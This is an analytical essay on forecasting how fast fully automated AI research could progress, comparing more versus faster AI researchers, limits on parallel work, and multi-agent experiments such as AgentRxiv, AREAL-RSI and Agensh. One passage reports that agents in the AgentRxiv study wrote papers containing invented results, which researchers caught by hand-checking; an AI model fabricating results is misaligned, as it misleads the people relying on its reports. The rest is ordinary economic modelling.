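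Suppose a mathematical proof has ten steps that each take a day. If the steps don't depend on each other, ten mathematicians can finish in one day by taking a step each. A single mathematician who thinks ten times as fast also needs one day. But if each step depends on the one before, the ten mathematicians need ten days, while the fast one still needs one. She also never has to explain a step to a colleague. So for pure thinking, one worker at ten times the speed gets at least as much done as ten equally able workers at normal speed. Ten people might still do better if they know different things.

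Waiting for experiments removes most of this advantage. Suppose a researcher takes a day to design an experiment and then waits nine days for the result. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast gets each result after 9.1 days instead of ten, so if each experiment depends on the last, she makes progress only 10% faster. If the experiments are independent and there are enough chips, ten ordinary researchers get ten results every ten days. She can match them by designing ten experiments on the first day and running them side by side, but if she runs one at a time, she gets only about one result in that period.

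When Davidson and Houlden treat speed and number separately, their formula for a fixed amount of experiment compute is

pace ∝ (N^λ · v)^α

N is the number of researchers and v is how fast each of them thinks. With λ = 0.6 and a weight for labour of α = 0.5, as before, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Both changes together make it 15 times as fast. The formula puts no limit on the gain from faster thinking, which is doubtful. For instance, in the example with the nine-day wait, even a researcher who thought instantly would get results only 11% more often.

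### An argument from 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 in the comments on one of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers do human work and get cheaper over time. Yudkowsky objected that the model left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson replied that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought.

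Yudkowsky thought this hid an important difference, because a hundred times as many people don't achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years. He imagined researchers running on computers that become a hundred times as fast. Their owner could run the same number of researchers at a hundred times the speed, a hundred times as many at the old speed, or any mix. The owner would choose whichever produced the most progress, so the gain must be at least as large as from running the same researchers a hundred times as fast. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

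Yudkowsky valued time over number because, he argued, science proceeds in rounds, with researchers picking the best ideas from one round and building on them in the next. More time allows more rounds, while more people only improve the best idea in each round. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is 3.2 above it. A hundred times as many people would therefore roughly double the gain per round, while a hundred times the speed would allow a hundred rounds in the time of one.

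The step about choosing the mix is sound, since the best of several options can't be worse than any one of them. But faster thinking amounts to speeding up time only if everything else the researchers need speeds up too. A chip designer who thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait for the factory to make a test chip.

The argument also assumes that a laboratory gets as much total work from its chips when it runs fewer, faster copies of a model. Suppose its chips can run 1,000 copies at normal speed, 100 copies at ten times the speed, or 10 copies at a hundred times the speed. With λ = 0.6, these options are equivalent to one researcher working 63, 158 and 398 times as fast, so the laboratory should choose the fewest and fastest copies. In practice, running a model faster reduces the total work the chips can do. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI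 R&D automation* mentions this loss but leaves it out of its figures. Making the copies ten times as fast is still worthwhile if it cuts the total work by a factor of less than 4.6 at λ = 0.6, or less than 1.3 at λ = 0.9.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt, who did most of the work on the essay, uses three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster progress would be if AI systems did all AI research. The companies have very different staff but the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

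| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of today's frontier laboratories | A few of the best, many ordinary hires | All among the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

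The differences in time represent differences in speed. AutomatedCorp stands for a company that has 10 million chips for one calendar year and whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so that each does fifty years of work in that year. SlowCorp stands for a company whose staff think 50 times more slowly than NormalCorp's. The argument has three premises:

1. SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to make as much progress as SlowCorp makes in total.
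2. The step from NormalCorp up to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp up to NormalCorp. Speed rises 50-fold in both cases, and the number of staff rises 50-fold instead of fivefold.
3. There is nothing special about the amount and quality of labour that laboratories have today, so a step up should help about as much as a step down of similar size would hurt.

This implies that AutomatedCorp's algorithms would improve at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp's. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Conversely, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect automation to speed up progress only a little.

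Greenblatt deliberately made the increase in staff (50-fold) ten times larger than the decrease (5-fold) to allow for crowding, which gets worse as a company grows. This is about the same as assuming that λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, because 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. The extra staff are therefore worth only about a threefold increase in speed, and most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its 50-fold increase in speed. With these figures and α = 0.5, Davidson and Houlden's formula gives about a 13-fold increase in pace before any allowance for better staff, which is close to Greenblatt's range.

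AutomatedCorp's researchers would have very little computing power for the amount of thinking they do. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that better algorithms will have greatly reduced the computing power that experiments need by then, so that training a model about as capable as GPT-4 might take 15,000 chip-hours. They also assume that a fifth of the chips run the researchers themselves. The remaining chips could complete about 4.7 million such training runs in a calendar year, or 23 per researcher. Each researcher does fifty years of work in that time, so they would get about one run for every two years of work. With the same algorithms, each of NormalCorp's employees could start four such runs a day.

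### Whether a step up is like a step down

The third premise is the weakest, because a company can lose a lot from slower staff and still gain little from faster ones. Suppose a project takes NormalCorp a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. If the staff thought 50 times more slowly, the project would take 25.5 years. If they thought 50 times faster, it would take a little over six months. The first premise would be right, since slower staff would be a disaster, but faster staff would speed up the project by a factor of only about 2, instead of 10 or 20. Faster thinking alone could give a factor of 20 only if waiting took up no more than about 3% of the original year.

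Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this objection in which a company has balanced its spending on salaries and chips, so a large change to either upsets the balance. They compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it.

Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference. AI research in 2025 used over ten million times as much computing power as it did at the time of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from twelve years earlier, so he doesn't think research works only within a narrow range of inputs. He adds that a laboratory can't get much faster employees by paying more. Human thinking speed is a biological accident, and there is no reason it should be the best speed for the computers of 2025.

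To support this, he imagines aliens who have as much computing power as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could ask whether they would gain much from becoming as fast and able as we are, and by the first premise they would. He argues that if we can't tell whether our position is more like theirs or closer to some limit, we should expect a similar gain from a further increase in speed and ability.

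This reasoning depends on not knowing anything specific about our position, as Greenblatt acknowledges. He thinks that only experiments, or a detailed account of how labour and computing power combine, could justify treating the two steps differently, and he doubts that anyone could build a reliable account without experiments. But there is some relevant evidence. One laboratory employee told Forethought that experiments were already queuing for chips. The slow aliens would be much less likely to have a queue, because they would take 50 times as long to think of each experiment. The queue is therefore a reason to expect less from the step up, although faster researchers could still help by designing smaller or better experiments.

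The step down to SlowCorp may also be too harsh. People need time to settle into a project, so they may get far less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for this, though having fifty years instead of one may bring a similar advantage. The changes in researcher quality also differ, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps researchers of that standard and raises everyone else to it. If the best few people matter most, losing them slows SlowCorp more than raising the others speeds up AutomatedCorp.

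### Objections from readers

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary large training run. Today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, so a company that suddenly had SlowCorp's ratio would fail whether or not labour was valuable. A company that had always had that ratio would have developed suitable methods, such as training runs that use far more chips and finish in a day. NormalCorp should be compared with that company, though the commenter had no idea how fast it would progress. It would certainly do better than the SlowCorp most people imagine, so the estimated tenfold loss is probably too high. The growth in computing power since AlexNet isn't a counterexample, because it was gradual and gave researchers time to adapt.

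Another reader objected that SlowCorp's training runs can't go 50 times as fast just because the company has 50 times as many chips. Greenblatt had asked people to ignore this problem and suggested imagining that each of SlowCorp's chips runs 50 times as fast instead. The reader proposed a version where every company has 200,000 chips for 50 years, but SlowCorp's staff work only four hours a year. SlowCorp would then have time for long experiments, and the reader thought it would achieve a lot more, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. This comparison is cleaner because the companies differ only in their staff and how much they can think.

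A third reader suspected that giving an experiment's designer more time to think brings steeply diminishing returns. If so, the two years of thinking that AutomatedCorp can put into each large training run might improve the run only slightly. The reader also thought that researchers learn which ideas are promising mainly by running experiments, which would limit what they could gain from thinking alone.

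Greenblatt also responded to the claim that laboratories need experiments close to the size of their largest models, rather than raw computing power. He suggested, with low confidence, that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and then run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this might mean giving up a factor of 1,000 in training computation, or a bit more than four years of progress in algorithms. A company whose algorithms improved 20 times as fast could make up for this large loss in about three months.

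Others worried about crowding, because a thousand research groups might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times each. One of them thought a speed-up of 10 more likely than 20 for this reason. Greenblatt replied that even with λ as low as 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would help as much as making workers about 5 times as fast (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8), and AutomatedCorp's workers are also 50 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, the extra speed alone would make progress 7 times as fast, while the extra workers alone, at λ = 0.4, would make it only 2.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate can therefore hold even with severe crowding, but not if faster thinkers would spend most of their time waiting.

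Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the speed-up in Forethought's interview scenario, which has 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. Their formula gives a speed-up of 15 times, and the other methods include surveys of researchers, with results between 10 and 28. They settle on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then. This is also a reason to lower Greenblatt's figure, though his AI researchers are faster and much more able.

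### Can many average researchers replace an exceptional one?

Adding researchers or speeding them up can't always make up for a lack of ability. Ten average programmers can replace one who fixes bugs ten times as fast. But if a problem needs an idea that no average researcher would ever have, a thousand average researchers won't solve it, and neither will one average researcher given a thousand years.

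Forecasters expect researchers' ability to matter a great deal. *AI 2027*, a scenario cited by Davidson and Houlden, forecasts a 5-fold speed-up from AI systems that match the best humans at coding but are worse at judging what to research, and a 417-fold speed-up from systems that match the best human researchers. Estimates based on a survey of laboratory researchers suggest smaller effects. In these estimates, a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would make progress 2.5 times as fast as a real one, and 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. To become 6.25 times as fast by hiring more median researchers, the all-median laboratory would need 21 times as many people if the exponent on the number of researchers is 0.6, and about 450 times as many if it is 0.3.

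Davidson and Houlden combine improvements in the ability, speed and number of AIs into one measure of software by converting them all into numbers of copies. If a more capable model speeds up progress as much as doubling the copies would, they count the software as having doubled. They start from the r of 1.4 for computer vision. A laboratory can use better training efficiency to train a more capable model, and they estimate that each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

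This conversion raises the estimate of r from 1.4 to 2.8, and further adjustments bring it down to 1.2. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling in the number of copies, and the other adjustments stayed in proportion, r would be about 0.6, and the software feedback loop would slow down instead of speeding up. The central forecast therefore depends on how many extra copies a gain in ability is worth, and there is little evidence about that.

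One reader objected to the idea of an exchange rate because they thought that, after a few months of rapid progress, the best AI researchers might make discoveries that no number of people could make in the same time. The reader imagined a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet. That person would approach research from a new direction and might find many easy discoveries that everyone else had missed, so past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would be a poor way to predict their progress.

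Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from greater ability, but defended the conversion for small steps. For example, researchers who are one standard deviation more productive might speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, the same as tripling the number of researchers. He assumed that every further standard deviation has the same effect. Researchers six standard deviations better would then make progress about 11 times as fast, and the model would count them as 729 times as many average researchers. He accepted that in reality perhaps no number of average researchers could match them. The model makes up for this by assuming that extra copies never become less useful than the exponent implies, which is unrealistic for real copies but reasonable if the "copies" mostly stand for greater ability. He hoped the two errors would roughly cancel out.

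It would therefore be a mistake to use the model to predict what a laboratory would gain from running 729 times as many copies of the same AI system. Davidson and Houlden quote Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain from better software might mean 1,000 times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable.

Davidson's assumptions implied that training AI researchers with ten times as much effective computation would make research four times as fast. A separate calculation, using the survey of laboratory researchers, gave a factor of only 2.2, which he took as a sign that he might have given ability too much weight. But the survey compared median researchers with top ones. He suspected that comparing the tenth-best researcher with the very best would show larger gains, because the very best has no equal who could already have made the easy discoveries.

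## How many workers one research problem can absorb

If λ is constant, enough researchers can produce any pace of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. He argues that no number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over.

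Suppose the factory would normally take 20 years to double its productivity. Ten minutes is about a millionth of that time. With λ = 0.75, and ignoring that ideas get harder to find, the standard equation implies that about 100 million times as many engineers could double productivity in ten minutes. Nobody would apply the equation to such a large increase, but forecasts about AI agents involve increases that are not much smaller. Even in the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort grows ten-million-fold in a decade.

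Trammell's limit can rise as technology improves, unlike the limit from Amdahl's law, which treats the share of the work that must be done in sequence as constant.

### A limit that moves

In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(L, M)

L is the research effort available, and M is the most effort that current methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these methods "parallelization technology". One of his examples is an accurate simulator of the factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's work on agent teams, which lets one project use more AI agents simultaneously.

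Suppose a laboratory's methods can use at most 5,000 researchers. Growing from 4,000 to 5,000 helps as much as the standard equation predicts, but growing from 5,000 to 50,000 adds nothing until the methods improve. This means λ keeps its usual value up to the limit and is zero beyond it. A real limit would probably be less abrupt, because some parts of a laboratory would run out of useful work before others.

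Trammell thinks M has usually grown fast enough to stay above L. If he is right, the historical data that economists use to estimate λ and r contain almost no information about where the limit is.

The limit matters most for the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that this loop could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast M grows. To illustrate, suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and each doubling of the technology triples the number of AI researchers the chips can run.

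1. M grows at least as fast as the workforce, so it also triples or better. The limit never matters, and the pace of progress rises by 22% with each doubling of the technology.
2. M grows faster than the technology but more slowly than the workforce, for example by a factor of 2.5. Progress still speeds up, but the pace rises by only 12% with each doubling.
3. M grows just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which here means that it doubles. The pace stays the same. Automating research may have raised it at the start, but it does not keep rising.

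So r must still be above 1 for the loop to speed up, but that is no longer enough. Forecasters would also need to know how fast M grows, which Trammell says hardly anyone has studied.

Newer forecasts still leave the limit out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects instead that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates the tasks that AI systems can do from those they can't, but keeps λ constant. It produces an accelerating loop in 49% of simulations. The weaker of the model's two conditions for such a loop is that a measure of returns exceeds 1, and his central estimate is 1.07. That measure is proportional to λ, so it would drop below 1 if λ were 7% lower for a huge AI workforce than in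 the past.

### Why extra workers run out of things to do

No laboratory could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, and that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the building needed to store them. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they learn what is worth trying from earlier results.

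He attributes the limit to serial work and coordination. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. A million researchers are useful only if they can spread out across the promising directions and combine their findings.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering only how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose each round doubles the ability of AI systems, the first round takes 12 months, and every later round takes half as long as the one before. There would then be infinitely many rounds within two years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Ability then doubles every month, which is extremely fast but no longer accelerating, until it approaches some final limit. This is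 much like Trammell's third case, except that better coordination wouldn't help, because a round takes at least a month however well the researchers work together.

### A gentler version of the limit

Useful work could also run out gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this possibility in a footnote, where they credit Trammell with the point. A growing population of AI researchers would start with the tasks that are easiest to share out, so each further group of researchers would have less to contribute. They replace the usual equation with

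g_A = θ · ln S

where g_A is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. They choose the units of S so that the elasticity is 0.75 today, the same as their usual λ. It then falls as S grows, because the elasticity of ln S is 1/ln S. After a tenfold increase in effort it is 0.28, and after a ten-million-fold increase it is 0.06.

The table compares this with a constant λ of 0.75 and with a hard limit, set for illustration at 100 times today's effort. Each entry shows how many times as fast progress would be.

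| Research effort | Constant λ | Hard limit at 100× | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.6× | 5.6× | 2.7× |
| 100× | 32× | 32× | 4.5× |
| 1,000× | 178× | 32× | 6.2× |
| 10,000,000× | 178,000× | 32× | 13× |

The logarithm has no maximum, but it gives less progress than the hard limit does over this whole range. The shape of the curve well before any limit can therefore matter more than whether a limit exists.

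With the logarithm, MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario no longer clearly produces a century of technological progress in a decade. The pace would reach 13 times the normal rate only at the end of the decade. If effort grew at a constant percentage rate, the pace would rise in a straight line from 1 to 13 times normal, averaging 7, and the decade would bring about 70 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote also assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, and they accept that dropping this assumption weakens the case further. But the logarithm is only one possible curve, and they offer no data showing that research follows it.

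### Whether AI agents would reach the limit

A new copy of an AI agent can start with everything the existing copies have learned, unlike a newly hired person, and copies can exchange code and experiment records directly. Trammell therefore expects M to jump when AI agents take over research. He adds that M would still be finite even after a large jump, so a workforce that keeps multiplying would eventually reach it.

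How soon the workforce would reach the limit depends on how it grows. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year. If the limit were 1,000 times the starting effort, the workforce would reach it in a little over four years. If the arrival of AI agents raised the limit another hundredfold, reaching it would take about three years longer. A forecaster interested only in the first year or two could probably ignore a limit that high. But the workforce may not grow so smoothly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That would be a sudden increase to a few thousand times its present staff, and a limit of 1,000 times would then matter immediately.

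Stronger crowding doesn't necessarily change a forecast by much. The review discussed in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* found that a heavier penalty for parallel work added five years to the timeline in an earlier model by Davidson. A commenter replied that strengthening the penalty by lowering its setting from 0.7 to 0.1 added only two or three years, depending on the other assumptions. But that test changed a constant penalty, so it couldn't show the effect of a limit that applies only after the workforce has grown a thousandfold.

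AI agents might run out of useful work sooner than people would, because copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell considers this a severe weakness at present. He suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins.

Suppose a laboratory asks n copies of a model how promising an idea is and averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as one from

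n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.25, ten copies are worth 3.1 independent judges and a thousand are worth 4. No number of copies would ever be worth more than 4. People's errors are correlated too, especially if they studied the same subject at the same few universities, but probably less so than those of identical copies.

Trammell expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can alter an AI model far more than anyone can alter a human brain. They could train copies on different material, and in time a team of AI agents might be more varied than a human team of the same size.

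### Small groups that share their results

Developers have started to test how much groups of agents gain from working together. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built automated "laboratories", each made up of several AI agents that read papers, run experiments and write up the results. The agents had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve more of the 500 problems in a mathematics test. The model solved 70.2% without any special technique.

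A single laboratory raised the score to 78.2% over 40 papers. When Schmidgall and Moor stopped a laboratory from reading its own earlier papers, the score stalled below 74%, so most of the progress came from building on previous work. They then ran three laboratories in parallel and let each read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory, and their best final score was 79.8%.

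If the seven papers are counted per laboratory, the three laboratories had written about 21 in total. The work up to that point would then have been almost perfectly divisible, with three laboratories about three times as fast as one and λ close to 1. But the three laboratories sometimes tried similar ideas, and by the end they had written 120 papers to gain 1.6 percentage points. They cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory.

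The 1.6 points could easily be luck. On a test of 500 questions, a technique with a true accuracy of 76% will often score two points higher or lower by chance, and the best of 120 scores is likely to be inflated more by chance than the best of 40. Some papers also contained invented results. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any score, and the $280 doesn't include the time this took.

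*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song et al., 2026) kept the number of agents at four and changed how they worked together. The agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. In the first arrangement they worked independently. In the second they shared their findings, and in the third they also took on specialised roles, with different instructions about what to try and different background knowledge. The study covered four kernels and two OpenAI models, the stronger GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven of the eight combinations of kernel and model produced working programs under all three arrangements.

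Sharing alone produced a faster final program than independent work in five of the seven cases. In the other two, both with Luna, the program was 13% and 31% slower. Sharing with roles gave the best result every time, with running times 2 to 28% below those from independent work. On one kernel, Luna's time rose from 0.523 to 0.593 milliseconds with sharing alone, but fell to 0.392 with both sharing and roles. This fits the idea that similar agents waste effort by converging on one approach and need a push to explore different ones. However, Zhou and colleagues ran each arrangement only once and didn't measure how varied the agents' attempts were.

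The study also compared its full system, a team of agents, with OpenAI's Codex agent on seven kernels. With the weaker model, Luna, the team made the kernels 2.3 times as fast as the originals on average, compared with 1.7 times for Codex. With the stronger model, Astra, the figures were 8.6 and 6.3, so Codex with Astra did far better than the team with Luna. Each agent in the team had an hour, as Codex did, so the team used more agent time in total, and the study did not compare them at equal cost.

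### Tests on training a language model

Trammell suggests measuring the limit itself by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem and a fixed period of time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Programmers already compete to train it as fast as possible, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 19 of their records. The study included 6,840 agent runs, which averaged about ten hours each. It varied the models, the search methods and the hints, but not the number of agents working together.

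Two studies come closer, using a similar task in which agents edit the program that trains a small model called nanochat. Their results differ. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better on this task than one. They did better than one on three other problems, raising the average best score on one of them by 21%. On that problem, their score rose by only 1.2% during the second half of the budget. Letting agents communicate did not prevent such slowdowns. In one extra test, 30 more proposals per agent improved the result by only 1.4%.

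In *AutoScientists* (2026), by contrast, agents formed three teams, which worked on the model's design, the training schedule and the optimiser (the method that adjusts the model's parameters). They found seven quite different improvements. A single agent had not proposed the earliest of these in any of its 100 attempts. A single agent's attempts build on each other, so they may all explore the same few directions. The result suggests that dividing a problem into areas can matter more than adding agents, but it doesn't show how much each additional team would add.

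### From ten agents to a thousand

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, varied the number of agents much more widely, on 12 tasks that included writing kernels, proving theorems and finding browser exploits. Every agent had 12 hours, and a program scored each attempt. The agents used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and worked alone or in teams whose members could post to a shared forum.

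The score of a group of independent agents is simply the score of its best member. If individual scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is roughly

μ + σ · √(2 ln N)

for large N. This is the same effect that Yudkowsky described for ideas in 2008, and it grows very slowly. In the experiments, the first 50 agents already achieved 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

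The best use of 100 agents was usually to form ten separate teams of ten and keep the best team's result. This beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average across all 12. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents scored 52 on average (standard deviation 12) and teams of ten scored 79 (standard deviation 8.5). If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 agents should score about 82 and the best of ten teams about 92, and the actual difference was slightly larger than that.

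Wang and colleagues found that one team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they tested a team that large. It also did worse than one team of 64, and on two tasks it did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. They attribute these results to copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly in a small team, but in a large one it can leave nearly everyone working on the same solution.

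These results on large teams are less reliable than the rest because they come from one to five runs per team size. The forum's index also showed teams of 64 and 100 only the newest and unread posts. A better forum might have raised the limit, in which case the forum would be an example of Trammell's M.

When a manager agent assigned all the work and the other agents couldn't talk to each other, teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks tested, because workers had to wait for the manager. The leader in Zhou and colleagues' system instead gave advice and passed on findings, while every agent worked on the whole problem.

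A team of ten small agents costs about as much as one or two agents using OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. For the price of five of the stronger agents, the teams got better results on four of eight tasks. On the network task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by only 0.7 points, while adding a second agent for the same 6 hours raised it by 5.4. Agents that get stuck this easily gain little from extra time, so the advantage of one fast worker over many slow ones may not apply to them.

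The largest test so far involved writing software rather than doing research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had up to 1,024 GPT-5.6-sol agents rebuild well-known programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. The agents had no manager. They announced which part they would work on, checked each other's changes and merged them into a shared program. The table shows the share of tests that the rebuilt programs passed. Pandoc, one of the five programs, converts documents between formats.

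| Agents | Agent-hours | Average of five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 48 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 192 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 768 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 6,144 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling up to 128 agents added 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added 1.4. Gains continued up to 1,024 agents, but the last 896 agents added only 4 points. The agents also worked differently in larger groups. With 128 agents, some began to specialise and to choose reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024, several took on combining other agents' work, so that no single agent held up the rest.

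*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for results of this kind:

score = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = a · log(bt + 1) · log(cN + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. When N is large, doubling g requires squaring the number of agents, for example from 100 to 10,000. This resembles the logarithm in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote but only weakly supports it, because the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns and a maximum score of 100 in advance. The curve would therefore flatten whatever the data looked like.

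### What the experiments imply about λ

λ describes how much sooner a larger group reaches the same result, while most of these experiments measure how much better its result is after a fixed time. The two can be very different. With 128 agents, the final pandoc score was 1.5 times as high as with one agent. Treating that as a 1.5-fold increase in pace would give a λ of only 0.08. But 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, and a single agent had still not done so after two hours. The group was therefore more than four times as fast, which implies a λ of at least 0.29.

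Eight agents took about an hour and a half to reach 30%, so 128 agents were roughly three times as fast. That gives a λ of about 0.4, close to the value that *GATE* assumes for human researchers. This figure is rough because Zhan and colleagues reported the times only to the nearest half-hour, and it covers only one program. AgentRxiv gives a λ of around 1 for the step from one laboratory to three. If useful work runs out gradually, λ should fall as groups grow, as it does here from about 1 to 0.4, but the two tasks are too different for this comparison to prove that explanation.

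The experiments also show that an estimate of λ for AI agents depends partly on how well they are organised. The same 100 agents did much better in ten teams than in one, and sharing findings helped or hurt depending on the model and on whether the agents had roles. This is good evidence for Trammell's idea that better methods can raise the amount of useful effort, but not for any particular limit on that amount.

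Benchmark problems may make large groups look less useful than they would be at a laboratory. A kernel's speed has a limit and a test score can't exceed 100%, so a few agents may find most of the possible improvements. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a stronger model, teams added little on the tasks that were already easy for it. A laboratory also has thousands of problems, so it would not put 1,000 agents on one kernel if it could put ten on each of a hundred problems.

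Other features of benchmarks make large groups look more useful. A program scores each attempt within minutes or hours, so the agents can tell which of their results is best. At a laboratory, the only reliable test of an idea may be a large training run, and few agents can run one. Benchmark experiments also last hours rather than months, so they leave out most of the waiting that concerns Trammell.

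In most of these tests, each new agent came with its own computing budget for running experiments, so the exponents describe the effect of adding both agents and computing power rather than agents alone.

A better test would give different numbers of agents the same chips and measure how long they take to reach a fixed result. Programmers could also take the past improvements from the NanoGPT record and add them to the original program one at a time, in different orders. If most of the improvements help on their own, a large group could have found them all at once. Any that help only after an earlier change probably couldn't have been found before it, however many people were looking.

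## Whether to measure a project against the whole community or the largest team

When a laboratory runs large numbers of AI agents, its research workforce can grow by a much larger factor than the world's. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 of the world's 50,000 AI researchers, then gains AI agents that do as much work as 100,000 human researchers. Its workforce is now 51 times as large, while the world's has only tripled. If λ is 0.5, a 51-fold increase makes progress 7.1 times as fast, but a threefold increase makes it only 1.7 times as fast.

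Both figures come from the same equation. The disagreement is about L, the number of researchers responsible for the laboratory's progress. L could count only the laboratory's own staff or the whole community of AI researchers in universities, companies and elsewhere.

### The case for counting everyone

Economists who apply the equation to a country count all of its researchers, because one company's discoveries eventually help the others. AI laboratories learn from each other too. If half of the improvements that a laboratory adopts in a year come from outside papers, its own staff would have to make three times as many discoveries to double its pace.

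*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with countries. Even if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to gain, the leading country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because its discoveries soon spread to the others. At the time, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, did keep pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species.

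In *GATE*, Epoch AI assumes that a single planner directs AI development worldwide, partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how companies compete. This is a reasonable way to forecast the world economy, but it can't show what one laboratory would gain by outgrowing the others.

A laboratory can build on published ideas without depending on the people who are publishing now, so the argument for counting everyone is weaker than it looks. Modern language models, for instance, still use the Transformer from 2017. In the equation, the Transformer is part of A, the level of technology, and a laboratory would still have it if every outside researcher stopped working. Outside researchers should count toward L only if their current work speeds up the laboratory's current progress. The number of borrowed ideas in a new model is therefore poor evidence about L unless many of them are recent.

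### The case for counting only the team

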